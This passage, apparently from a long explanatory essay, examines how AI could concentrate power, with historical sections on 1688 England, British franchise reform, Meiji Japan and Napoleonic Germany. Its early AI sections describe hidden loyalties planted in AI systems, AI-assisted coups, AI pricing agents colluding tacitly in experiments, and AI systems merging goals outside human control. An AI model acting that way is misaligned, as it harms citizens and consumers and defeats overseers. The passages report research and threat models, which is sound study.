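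The leaders of an AI company could also make its systems secretly loyal to themselves. If AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, each generation could pass the hidden loyalty to the next, until it reached systems that armies use. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design. The group might not need a large force, because coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions that persuaded the rest of the army to stay out.

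Forethought wrote in 2025 that these scenarios would require AI far more capable than any that existed then. The best evidence for them is that large undertakings have so far needed many people. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a career-advice briefing from 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to persuade such workforces that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to persuade AI systems trained to obey them.

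*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them, because each firm would replace its staff with AI to keep up with its competitors. People influence governments and markets on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because firms need them as workers and customers, and governments need them to work and pay taxes. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

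This could weaken even a well-organised group, such as the merchants whose boycott would have cost a ruler about 6,000, more than the 4,000 he would have gained by robbing them all. If AI systems under his control could replace half of the lost trade, the boycott would cost him only about 3,000, and he would gain by robbing everyone. The threat of a boycott would stop deterring him once he could replace more than a third of the trade.

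In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme case in which the rich no longer need workers. They would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no selfish reason to pay for a basic income. Carvalho considers this a small but serious risk.

Laws and elections might still protect people who had lost their economic importance. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic, probably because the country had strong institutions before it found oil. But the government still needs Norwegian police officers, soldiers and judges. Norway's example suggests that a democracy can survive without depending entirely on its citizens' taxes, but it isn't evidence that a democracy could survive without needing their cooperation.

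### Knowing and commanding from the centre

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy efficiently, because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper may know which customers want peppermint ice cream, but she could not write down everything she knows and send it to a ministry.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can collect such knowledge. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager can work to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the café, she could still profit from this knowledge after falling out with headquarters, so she can bargain for a good share of the income. If headquarters owns the café, she has less bargaining power and makes less effort. As long as the knowledge stays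 in her head, the business as a whole does better if she owns the café.

Now suppose AI can extract what she knows from sales records and conversations, so that headquarters can own the knowledge too. Which arrangement is better then depends largely on two numbers. One, λ, is how many times more her extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, is the fraction of that effort's value she could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

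λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could get a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is better once coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. If she could get nothing alone, central ownership is better with any gain from coordination.

The manager may well be worse off even though the business earns more. Headquarters used to need what she knew, but now she has little to withhold, so she would fare worse if the two sides failed to agree. The same could happen to the factory's workers if the owner recorded their skills and trained machines to replace them.

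Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, although much of it concerns older information technology. But AI could have the opposite effect, for example by letting a small café do its own accounts and marketing without joining a chain. Some knowledge will also remain hard to collect because people have a reason to hide it. For example, no sales record shows the lowest price at which a homeowner would accept an ugly building, though a company with enough data about her might make a good guess.

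For governments, there is more direct evidence that AI strengthens central control. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also found about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition firms and security agencies, such as local police, among almost three million government contracts.

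Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. This makes the technology's effects hard to measure, because the places that buy most are often those that expect trouble. So the researchers used the weather, which influences whether people protest but which the police can't control. They asked if weather that usually goes with more unrest had the same effect where the police had more facial recognition.

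Such weather had about a quarter less effect where security agencies had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition (a common measure of how much places differ). A similar increase in facial recognition and surveillance cameras together halved the effect. Facial recognition in places such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use rather than from having a modern local government. Police forces also hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and more of the new staff worked at desks, which matters because a government that relies on fewer officers in the street has fewer who might refuse an order.

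The firms benefited too. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, some of it for ordinary businesses. Repression therefore helped pay for better technology, which the government could then buy.

The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain, and places with more facial recognition may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Phones and social networks increased protest in Africa and Russia, so digital technology has helped protesters as well as governments. Where courts are independent, the law can limit how police use this technology. The European Union, for example, bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats.

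### Cartels and conspirators

Landlords could use AI to coordinate as easily as their tenants could, perhaps without ever meeting. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had AI models set prices for four competing sellers. Each model received all the sellers' recent prices and its own sales, with instructions to maximise its long-run profit. The models could not communicate, and the instructions did not mention cooperation.

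Each product cost 1.00 to make. Ordinary competition would produce a price of 1.33, while a monopolist who owned all four firms would charge 2.05 and make about two and a half times the profit. The high price is hard to maintain, because a seller who cuts it to 1.50 while the others hold theirs raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds, with these results over the last 50:

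| Models setting the prices | Average price | Share of the extra profit from monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | None |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices usually drifted so high that many customers stopped buying. This hurt customers even more than a successful cartel would have. Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, so more capable models might behave differently.

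Competition law generally requires evidence of an agreement, and these models never made one. It would also be hard to decide whom to blame, because Gemini did most to keep prices high in the mixed markets, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less.

Other experiments suggest that such collusion can break down easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient AI sellers charged about 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one of them prioritised immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's past prices. With five sellers it was only 3%. But with three sellers it was 36%, and pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference. Collusion would therefore be a greater risk in a town where three landlords own most of the homes than in a city with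 hundreds of landlords.

How a firm sets up its AI system also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw a full record of their rivals' prices. Agents moved towards competitive prices when they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only occasionally. Regulators could therefore help by restricting the data that competitors share. The US Justice Department took this approach in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords.

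Evidence from real markets is rarer, but Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Software that privately collects conditional pledges could bring together officers who favour a coup as well as tenants planning a rent strike. To look for coup plots, the operator would have to read the pledges, and a government could then demand the names of peaceful protesters.

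### AI systems that merge their goals

AI systems may find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. Wei Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) suggests that two systems with different goals could merge into one. If each system's goals took the form of a utility function (a formula that scores possible outcomes), the merged system could maximise a weighted average of the two functions.

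This could solve a commitment problem that people find very difficult. In the earlier example of two equally strong countries, one attacked because the other would soon be stronger and could not be trusted to keep sharing the territory's income. Two AI systems in that position could agree to hand everything they controlled to a merged successor that gave their goals equal weight, and then shut themselves down so that neither would be left to break the deal the following year.

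People might do badly out of such deals. The economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live among far more capable machines as retirees live in a foreign country. The humans would have few useful skills, but the laws that kept the peace among the machines would also protect human property. Dai answers that merged systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on the machines to preserve those laws.

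Dai also sees a problem for safety measures. Suppose one company's AI system lets people shut it down or correct it, and another's does not. The two systems could not easily merge, because the people who control the first would gain control over the second's goals too. If merging brought a large advantage, companies that kept this control might lose to those that did not.

One objection is that current AI systems have no utility function that anyone could copy into a successor. They are trained neural networks, and nobody can reliably read their goals. Each system would also have to check that the other was not misrepresenting its goals or keeping a spare copy of itself elsewhere. A system that expected a merger would have a reason to exaggerate what it needed. More advanced systems might be able to inspect each other thoroughly enough to prevent such deception, but that is a further assumption.

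The systems' owners could also refuse. They control the computers, at least to begin with, and a company has little reason to let its AI system give half its resources to a competitor's goals. In Lee's experiment, the market with one model of each kind was close to competitive, which is a little evidence that different systems don't cooperate automatically. But those were small models choosing prices, so we can infer little from the result about systems capable enough to redesign themselves.

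### What decides the balance

The answer depends largely on who has access to the strongest systems. In the trials of AI negotiators, people with weaker models got somewhat worse prices, and a much larger gap in capability could matter far more in a struggle for political power. Several companies now develop systems of broadly similar capability. If they keep competing for customers, ordinary people and small organisations will be able to use AI that is not far behind the best.

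This could change if AI took over most AI research. A company slightly ahead might then improve its systems faster than its rivals could, and Forethought thinks the danger of a coup would be much greater with a single leading project. Competition would also leave part of the problem unsolved, because ten equally good AI companies could replace the factory's workers as easily as one. Carvalho points out that the market power of AI companies depends on how cheaply rivals can catch up, but that workers could lose their importance either way.

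The balance also depends on whom the AI systems obey. Forethought recommends that armies buy their systems from several suppliers, train them to put the law above any commander, have them independently checked for hidden loyalties, and let no single person control enough of them to stage a coup. Such safeguards could sometimes work better than human conscience. Frightened or well-paid soldiers may carry out an illegal order, whereas thousands of copies of an AI system would probably all refuse it if the system were well designed, and all obey it if it were badly designed.

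A head of state who wanted a coup could try to remove these safeguards first. This would be harder if the suppliers had built the limits into the systems, or if the legislature had its own experts who could see what was happening. Forethought also argues that powerful people have a reason to support safeguards while none of them knows who would otherwise seize control. That reason weakens once one of them has a clear lead, so the safeguards need to be in place before then.

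Finally, it matters whether AI makes attack or defence cheaper. Suppose a town has property worth 100 and can spend 40 on protecting it. If every 1 it spends forces an attacker to spend 3, an attack would cost 120 and nobody would gain from it. If every 1 forces an attacker to spend only 1, an attack would cost 40 and be well worth making, so the town would no longer be safe even though it is no poorer.

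Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, for example to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. But an attacker may need only one weakness that the defenders have missed. The balance between attack and defence will probably differ for hacking, propaganda and physical weapons, so a group that is secure against one could be helpless against another. Wide access to AI arms attackers as well as defenders, which makes it a better safeguard where defence is easy.

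Cheap defence would protect what people already have, but it would not make others depend on them. If the factory's owner replaced all his workers, they could be safe in their homes and still have no way to make him bargain over their wages or the smoke.

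## How have institutions that restrain rulers come about?

Rulers have usually accepted limits on their power when a crisis left them weak. The people who imposed those limits mostly relied on laws, habits and organisations that were already old. Scholars tend to see the change as sudden if they study the crisis and gradual if they study what came before it. They have argued about this at length in the cases of England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced one king with another, and the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Britain.

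### Why people would not lend to the king

England's kings in the early seventeenth century needed loans, but lenders had good reason not to trust their promises. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes a loan of nearly £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10%. At the end of the year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for the next several years. The Crown later cut the rate to 8% and did not repay the lenders until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

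A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay. Suppose he owes 100, and if he defaults, he will lose future loans worth 15 a year to him. At an interest rate of 10%, those loans are worth 150 today, so he repays. But if he is fighting a war and has only an even chance each year of keeping his throne, they are worth about 12.5, and he keeps the 100. North and Weingast argue that concern for reputation often failed to make European rulers repay, because they were often at war and wars were becoming more expensive.

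Parliament offered taxes in exchange for limits on royal power, but the kings refused the limits and found money elsewhere. They sold Crown lands and monopolies, and dismissed judges who ruled against them. By withholding taxes, Parliament encouraged the behaviour it was trying to stop. The civil war of the 1640s, the execution of Charles I and the return of the monarchy in 1660 did not settle the dispute over royal power. In 1672, Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

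The Crown then came close to winning. In the 1680s it rewrote the charters of many towns that elected members of Parliament, and only one of the 104 members these towns returned belonged to the Whigs, the party that opposed the king. But James II then alienated his own supporters, who joined the Whigs against him. His Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, landed with an army in November 1688, and James fled.

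### How Parliament made the king's promises believable

North and Weingast argue that the settlement after 1688 worked because the new king could no longer break his promises on his own. He could not raise a tax or change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which also gained the right to check how he spent the money it granted. He could not dismiss judges for ruling against him. He also knew that Parliament's supporters had removed two kings within forty years. In return, Parliament gave him enough revenue for a major war against France, so he had less reason to break his promises.

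The king Acemoglu describes could not make a believable promise because nobody could enforce it. William III's promises were more believable because Parliament could enforce them, and it represented wealthy people who stood to lose if he broke them.

According to North and Weingast, Parliament could not easily start seizing people's property itself, because the Crown, Parliament and the courts could each obstruct a scheme that favoured one group at public expense. Parliament had also destroyed the Crown's central administrative machinery in 1641, and many people would have opposed rebuilding it. The governing Whigs drew support from merchants and other commercial interests who did not want interference with the courts.

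The Bank of England, founded in 1694, added another restraint. Its owners were the subscribers to a large government loan, and later loans to the Crown went through the Bank. If the government had stopped paying interest on the original loan, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments and could not have lent any more. The king could therefore no longer cheat one group of lenders and turn to another. The original loan was fully subscribed within two weeks, faster than the organisers had expected.

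Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40% of the country's annual output. The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. Lenders had probably become more confident of being repaid, since the government was borrowing far more and still paying lower rates.

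### Was 1688 a turning point?

The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it first appears. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that some of the decline had little to do with Parliament. Britain paid no less than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier working paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, named after North and Weingast's paper, Sussman and Yafeh found that the extra interest lenders demanded for risk even increased in the decades after 1688.

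People did lend the government far more than before, but they may have had several reasons for doing so. The essays in *Questioning Credible Commitment* argue that Parliament's backing alone was not enough to convince lenders that government debt was safe and easy to sell.

*Design and evolution in institutional development* (Murrell, 2017) traces the history of every clause in the settlement's two main laws and questions whether the settlement was new. Of the fifteen measures in the Bill of Rights of 1689, nine restated existing law, three extended it slightly, and three were new. Two of the new measures dealt with religion, and the third banned a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. William ignored this ban until Parliament used its control of taxes against him, as it had done to Charles II in the 1670s.

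The Act of Settlement of 1701 had nine measures. Five were new, and Parliament soon repealed or weakened most of those five. Murrell found only one clause in either law that was formally new, lasted, and had much to do with property or public finance. This clause protected senior judges from dismissal at the king's whim. Yet rulers had already appointed judges on those terms in 57 of the previous 70 years, and the clause did not take effect until 1714.

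Murrell concludes that English institutions developed mainly by trial and error, as Hayek believed. Parliament's control of taxation dated from the Middle Ages. In 1641, Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that kings had used to override ordinary judges. By the time William of Orange arrived, most of the principles in the Bill of Rights had been familiar for decades.

Murrell also studied the timing of change in 58 sets of figures, covering prices, wages, farming, publishing, crime, patents and taxes. For each set, he found the year that best divided the figures into two periods with different averages. If 1688 had transformed England, many of these years should have come soon afterwards. Half of them came before 1688, and 18 came between 1688 and 1710, about as many as chance would produce.

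However, wheat prices had no obvious reason to respond quickly to a change in how the king borrowed money. Murrell's figures show that the government's own finances did respond, with direct taxes shifting to a higher level around 1689 and total government revenue around 1692, each date accurate to within a year or two. War was part of the reason, but earlier kings had also needed money for wars and failed to get it.

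Parliament's role also changed faster than the law did. The Bill of Rights required only that Parliament meet "frequently", a weaker rule than the 1664 act requiring a meeting every three years, which Charles II had still broken. But Parliament has met every year since 1689, probably because William needed it to grant money for the war each year and his successors came to depend on that money too. The revolution seems to have suddenly changed public finance and how often kings had to deal with Parliament, but it changed the law and the wider economy much less.

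### Why the rich shared the vote

In 1830, most men and all women still could not vote for the Parliament that restrained the king. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why the elites of several European countries later gave poorer people the vote, knowing that the new voters might tax the rich. They argued that elites feared revolution and could not prevent it by promising higher taxes and help for the poor, because nobody would have believed that the help would last.

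Suppose an elected government would take 20 a year from the rich and give it to the poor. A revolution would destroy so much wealth that the poor would gain only 10 a year, and they can threaten one only in unusual years, say one in ten, when food is expensive and the army is unreliable. If the rich promise 20 a year but keep control of the government, they will pay only in years when they fear a revolution, including this one. The poor can therefore expect 20 this year and an average of 2 a year after that, or 38 over ten years. They would reject this promise, since a revolution would bring them 100 over the same period, but accept the right to vote, which would bring them 200.

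If the poor were well enough organised to threaten a revolution in eight years out of ten, the same promise would give them an expected 164 over ten years, and they would have no need to revolt. The rich could then keep power as long as they kept paying. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance for workers long before it became a democracy.

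Britain's Reform Act of 1832 seems to fit their argument in some ways. Earl Grey, the prime minister, presented it as a way to avoid revolution. By the figures Acemoglu and Robinson used, it increased the electorate from about 490,000 to 810,000, roughly one in seven adult men. An act of 1867 gave the vote to many urban workers, and another in 1884 extended it to many farm labourers. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that the extra interest investors demanded on British government debt fell sharply as reform bills advanced and passed, which suggests that investors expected reform to calm the country. But investors would presumably have welcomed any end to a crisis, including one achieved by force.

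The details fit Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation less well. Most of the new voters in 1832 were middle class, and two years later the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law that made it harder for poor people to get help. They can reply that a revolution would have needed middle-class support, so winning over the middle class was enough to prevent it. If so, the Act worked by dividing the government's opponents rather than by guaranteeing help to the poor.

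Fear of revolution did not always lead to reform. The Chartists, a mass movement demanding the vote for all men, presented huge petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848. Parliament rejected all three, and many of the movement's leaders were imprisoned. Parliament did extend the vote in 1867, a year after riots in London, but the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli also wanted to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Historians such as Gertrude Himmelfarb have given more weight to this rivalry than to fear of revolution.

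### A test of the fear of revolution

In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck looked for the effect of fear. From the summer of 1830, farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines, burned hayricks and demanded higher wages. They often signed their threats "Captain Swing", which gave the Swing riots their name. Most of the almost 3,000 incidents happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The second election was largely about the Reform Bill.

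Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared these counts with the share of each constituency's seats that supporters of reform won in 1831. Places that rioted may have favoured reform already, so Aidt and Franck took account of earlier election results and other differences between constituencies. They found that voters with more riots nearby were more likely to elect reformers.

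This is good evidence that unrest helped to bring about reform. These voters were choosing to share a privilege they already had, as the theory predicts. But some may have acted out of sympathy for hungry labourers, or because they blamed the previous government for losing control, rather than from fear of a revolution. The study also does not test Acemoglu and Robinson's most distinctive claim, that people would have accepted a promise of help if they had been able to rely on it. The labourers got no help. The courts had 19 of them hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia, and most farm labourers could not vote until after 1884.

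### Democracy by mistake

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rulers understand their situation and give up power because the alternatives are worse. Daniel Treisman tested this against every transition to democracy since 1800 in *Democracy by Mistake* (2020). He considered several theories in which rulers share power deliberately, whether to prevent a revolution, persuade citizens to fight in wars or defeat rivals within the elite. Together, these theories could explain at most a third of cases. In about two-thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and lost it through their own mistakes.

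Some rulers called an election or started a war they expected to win. Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on his rule in 1988 and lost. Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war to Britain, and handed power to an elected government the next year. Others ignored protests until it was too late, began small reforms they could not control, or chose a successor who secretly favoured democracy.

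Classifying a decision as a mistake requires judgement, because a failed gamble can look foolish afterwards even if it was the ruler's best chance. A general who expects to lose power within a year may be right to risk a war he will probably lose. Treisman's figures would change if historians reclassified some cases, but it would still be hard to argue that most democracies began as planned concessions by their rulers.

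For a ruler's mistake to lead to restraints on power, somebody must also be ready to exploit it. Pinochet's defeat led to elections partly because Chile's opposition parties, many of them much older than the dictatorship, had united to campaign against him. James II's quarrel with his own supporters looks like a similar case, though it happened well before the period Treisman studied. Parliament already knew how to collect taxes and control spending, so it could quickly take advantage of his fall.

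### How much can a short period decide?

Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) offers a way to study such moments. A critical juncture is a short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to have a lasting effect. They judge how critical a period was partly by comparing its length with the length of its effects. Parliament and William reached their main agreements within about a year, and North and Weingast think the resulting balance of power lasted for more than sixty. By that estimate, the effects lasted more than sixty times as long as the bargaining.

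Capoccia and Kelemen also ask how much the period changed the chances of the eventual outcome. If England had been very likely to get a strong Parliament anyway, the bargaining of 1689 made little difference. Historians therefore have to ask what else people could realistically have done at the time. A critical juncture need not end in change, because people can come close to changing their institutions and then decide against it.

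The critical-juncture account fails in a particular case if the alternatives were never realistic or if the effects soon faded. Murrell's history of the two laws is evidence against treating 1689 as a critical juncture in English law, since most of the clauses repeated what lawyers already accepted. It is weaker evidence against treating 1688 as a critical juncture in the struggle for power, because the Crown had nearly succeeded in filling Parliament with its supporters.

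### Change without a crisis

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) that institutions can also be transformed without a decisive moment. One way, which they call layering, is to add new rules to old ones. The founding of the Bank of England, for example, left the king in place but changed how he could borrow. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where opponents of change can block the repeal of existing rules but can't stop additions.

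People can also reinterpret a rule to serve a new purpose, which is known as conversion. In the seventeenth century, English lawyers turned Magna Carta, a 1215 settlement between a king and his barons, into a source of rights for everyone. But rulers can do the same. The Stuart kings used patents, which were originally meant to encourage inventions, to sell monopolies in established trades such as soap and starch.

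Finally, a rule can stay the same while the world around it changes, which Mahoney and Thelen call drift. In 1830, Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, still elected two members of Parliament, while the large industrial city of Manchester elected none. Manchester's population had grown, but Parliament had neglected to update the constituencies. A ruler's power can also weaken through neglect. No British monarch has refused consent to an act of Parliament since 1708, although no law has taken away the power to do so.

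Small changes happen almost everywhere, so finding some before a crisis does not prove that they caused what followed. The gradual account needs evidence that these changes had already altered what people could do. It would count against the account if power had shifted abruptly in a way that earlier changes could not explain, or if rulers could easily have reversed those changes. Both the jump in government revenue around 1690 and the rewriting of town charters in the 1680s count against a purely gradual account of the English case. The rewriting of the charters showed how quickly a king could undo decades of parliamentary progress.

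### When elites extend their privileges to everyone

Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast tried to explain the whole process in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009). They argue that in most societies powerful people keep the peace by dividing privileges, such as land, offices and the right to trade, among themselves. Each of them then has something to lose from fighting, but everyone else is excluded. Someone who wants to start a company, for example, needs a favour from the ruler.

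They think elites can open these privileges to other people only after meeting three conditions. Elites must have reliable laws for dealings among themselves, so that a lord who loses the king's favour does not lose his land as well. Elites must also have organisations that outlive their members, including a state whose promises still hold after the ruler dies. And the state must hold unified political control over everyone who can use organised violence, so that no lord can settle a dispute with his own army.

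Meeting these conditions can take centuries. Opening up to people outside the elite may then take fifty years or less, because elites already have rules that do not depend on who a person is. Until 1844, starting a company with its own legal identity in Britain generally required a royal charter or a special act of Parliament. A new law then allowed businesses to register if they met published conditions. Courts and investors already knew how to deal with companies, so Parliament only had to change who could form one.

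The three conditions make it possible for a country to open its economy and politics, but do not guarantee that it will. If a country opened permanently while rival lords still had private armies, that would be strong evidence against the theory. One country where elites met all three conditions for centuries and still shut everyone else out would not strictly disprove it, but several would suggest that something more important was missing, perhaps a threat of revolution or a ruler's mistake.

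### Long preparation and a short crisis

Parliament passed the Reform Act in fifteen months, after decades of preparation. In 1785 the prime minister, William Pitt, proposed removing seats from some of the smallest constituencies, but the Commons refused. In 1819, cavalry killed at least a dozen people at a meeting in Manchester calling for reform. The Tories, the main opponents of reform, split in 1829 over whether to allow Catholics to sit in Parliament, and the Whigs formed a government the following year.

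Their first Reform Bill passed an early vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. After its opponents defeated the government on a detail, Grey called the election that Aidt and Franck studied and won a large majority. The House of Lords rejected a second bill in October, and rioters burned parts of Bristol. In May 1832, the king reluctantly agreed to appoint enough new lords to pass a third, and the threat made the bill's opponents give way. Parliament might have delayed reform for years if the Tories had stayed united or a single vote had gone the other way in March, but no bill could have passed so quickly without decades of argument from reformers.

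Weingast came to a similar view about constitutions in general, writing in 2005 that both crises and continuing adjustment seem necessary for a constitution to last for generations (quoted in Murrell). North and Weingast had accepted that the common law and a strong economy might eventually have forced responsible government on the Stuarts in England, though they thought it would have taken longer.

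They are less sure that old laws could have survived a stronger king. If the Crown had possessed a standing army in the 1640s, they argue, England might have gone the way of France and Spain, where kings ruled with far fewer restraints. James II did have a standing army in 1688, but several of his senior officers deserted to William.

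## When has rapid reform from above worked, and when has it failed?

In the best-known cases, rapid reform from above lasted where capable officials carried it out and enough people gained from it to defend it later. It did most harm where a government told people in detail how to live and work and ignored their objections. England's Parliament had to win concessions from its kings, whereas Japan's Meiji leaders, Napoleon, Tanzania's president and the American occupiers of Japan could largely issue orders. Even those who could issue orders risked breaking something they did not understand, or seeing people return to the old rules once the pressure eased.

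### Meiji Japan

Until 1868, a hereditary military ruler, the shogun, governed Japan together with some 260 lords. Each lord had a domain with its own taxes, officials and army. The warriors in these armies, the samurai, lived on hereditary stipends and, with their families, made up about 5% or 6% of the population. Western warships had recently forced the shogun to sign humiliating trade treaties, and many samurai concluded that a divided country could not defend itself. In January 1868, samurai from a few south-western domains seized power in the name of the fifteen-year-old emperor Meiji, and then won a short civil war.

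The new leaders began cautiously. In 1869 they persuaded the lords to give the emperor nominal control of their domains, but let them stay on as governors. Then, in August 1871, they gathered about 10,000 loyal troops in Tokyo, summoned the lords and announced that the domains were abolished. Appointed governors took over. The lords lost their armies and their right to tax, but each kept a personal income equal to a tenth of his domain's revenue. The government also took on the domains' debts and the duty to pay their samurai. Many domains were close to bankruptcy, so some lords did rather well from the change, and none of them fought it.

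Two laws in 1873 went further. Conscription made men liable for three years' military service at the age of 20, which ended the samurai's monopoly on bearing arms. The land tax replaced payments in rice, which had varied from village to village, with a yearly cash payment of 3% of a field's assessed value. Farmers received title deeds and could now sell or mortgage their land, but they owed the same tax even when the harvest was bad.

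Samurai stipends made up about a third of government spending. In 1876 the government forced all samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds, on terms that favoured the poorest. The smallest stipends became bonds worth up to 14 years' income and paying 7% interest, which could replace 98% of the old income. The largest became bonds worth as little as five years' income and paying 5%, which could replace as little as 25%. But even the poorer samurai lost out, because officials had already cut many stipends and inflation soon reduced what the interest would buy.

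The following year Saigo Takamori, who had helped command the troops in Tokyo in 1871, led at least 30,000 men from the Satsuma domain in revolt. A garrison made up largely of conscripts held Kumamoto castle against him for about fifty days, and the government crushed the rebellion by September. The war cost the government most of a year's revenue, but no samurai army challenged it again.

The leaders also changed course when things went wrong. After large uprisings by farmers in late 1876, they cut the land tax from 3% to 2.5%. They rewrote their first national school plan, copied mainly from France, when it proved too expensive. They took much longer to share power. The constitution of 1889 created an elected chamber, but only about 1% of the population could vote for it, and the army and navy answered to the emperor rather than to the cabinet.

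Japan industrialised quickly and defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. The reforms also did harm. When rice prices fell in the early 1880s, many farmers could not pay the fixed tax and lost their land, and by the early 1890s tenants farmed about 40% of the country's farmland. In the 1930s, army officers used their independence from elected politicians to push the country into war.

Japan's ruling class, the samurai, gave up a great deal with surprisingly little fighting. The historian Thomas Smith argued in *Japan's Aristocratic Revolution* (1961) that most samurai had long before left the land and become salaried officials in castle towns, so they had no estates from which to resist. Their domains had also kept land registers and collected taxes for more than two centuries, so the new government could take over working offices and many of the men who ran them.

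### German territories under French rule

French armies controlled the Rhineland by 1795, and Napoleon later put his relatives in charge of new German states such as Westphalia and Berg. The French abolished the guilds, which had decided who could practise a trade, and allowed peasants to buy their way out of feudal dues. They also gave nobles and commoners the same civil law. The main losers were the nobility, the clergy and the families who controlled the towns.

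After Napoleon fell, the old rulers returned to Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel and reversed most of these changes. Most of the Rhineland went to Prussia, which had begun its own similar reforms after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. The Rhineland kept the French codes, partly because people who had gained standing under French rule campaigned to keep them.

Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, used this episode to test the belief, which they associate with Hayek, that institutions have to evolve and nobody can successfully design them. Governments usually choose when to reform, so a country that reforms and then grows may have been about to grow anyway. The French, however, conquered territory to protect their borders and spread their revolution, not because it had good prospects for industry.

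Acemoglu and colleagues compared 19 German territories between 1700 and 1900, using the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000 as a rough measure of prosperity. French rule lasted 19 years in two of these territories, three to six years in six others, and never reached the remaining eleven. Among territories west of the river Elbe, 11.8% of people in the French-ruled ones lived in towns in 1800, compared with 8.5% in the others. By 1900 the figures were 43.6% and 35.6%. The main estimate is that 19 years of French rule raised the share of a territory's people living in towns by about 12 percentage points by 1900, and almost all of the effect appeared after 1850. The researchers think the French reforms mattered little until there were railways and factories to invest in.

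The estimate is uncertain. The result for 1900 alone could easily be due to chance. Together, the results for 1850, 1875 and 1900 fall just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance, and far short if small territories count as much as large ones. The raw figures are also ambiguous, because the French-ruled territories' lead grew in percentage points but shrank proportionally, from 39% to 22%. Acemoglu and colleagues say it is fairly clear that the reforms did no harm, but that the benefit is significant only in some versions of the analysis.

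They also estimated the effect of the reforms themselves. For each territory, they counted how many years it had had a civil code with equality before the law, free peasants, a way to end feudal landholding, and no compulsory guilds. Each additional year of reform was associated with an urban share of the population about 0.29 percentage points higher. By 1900, the French-ruled territories had had the reforms for about 18 years longer on average than the others west of the Elbe, which would account for about five points of the eight-point gap between them.

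This step depends on the dates, which Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, dispute. They dropped the abolition of serfdom, because it had practically disappeared in much of western Germany before the French arrived, and changed 31 of the 57 remaining dates. Most of the gap then disappeared:

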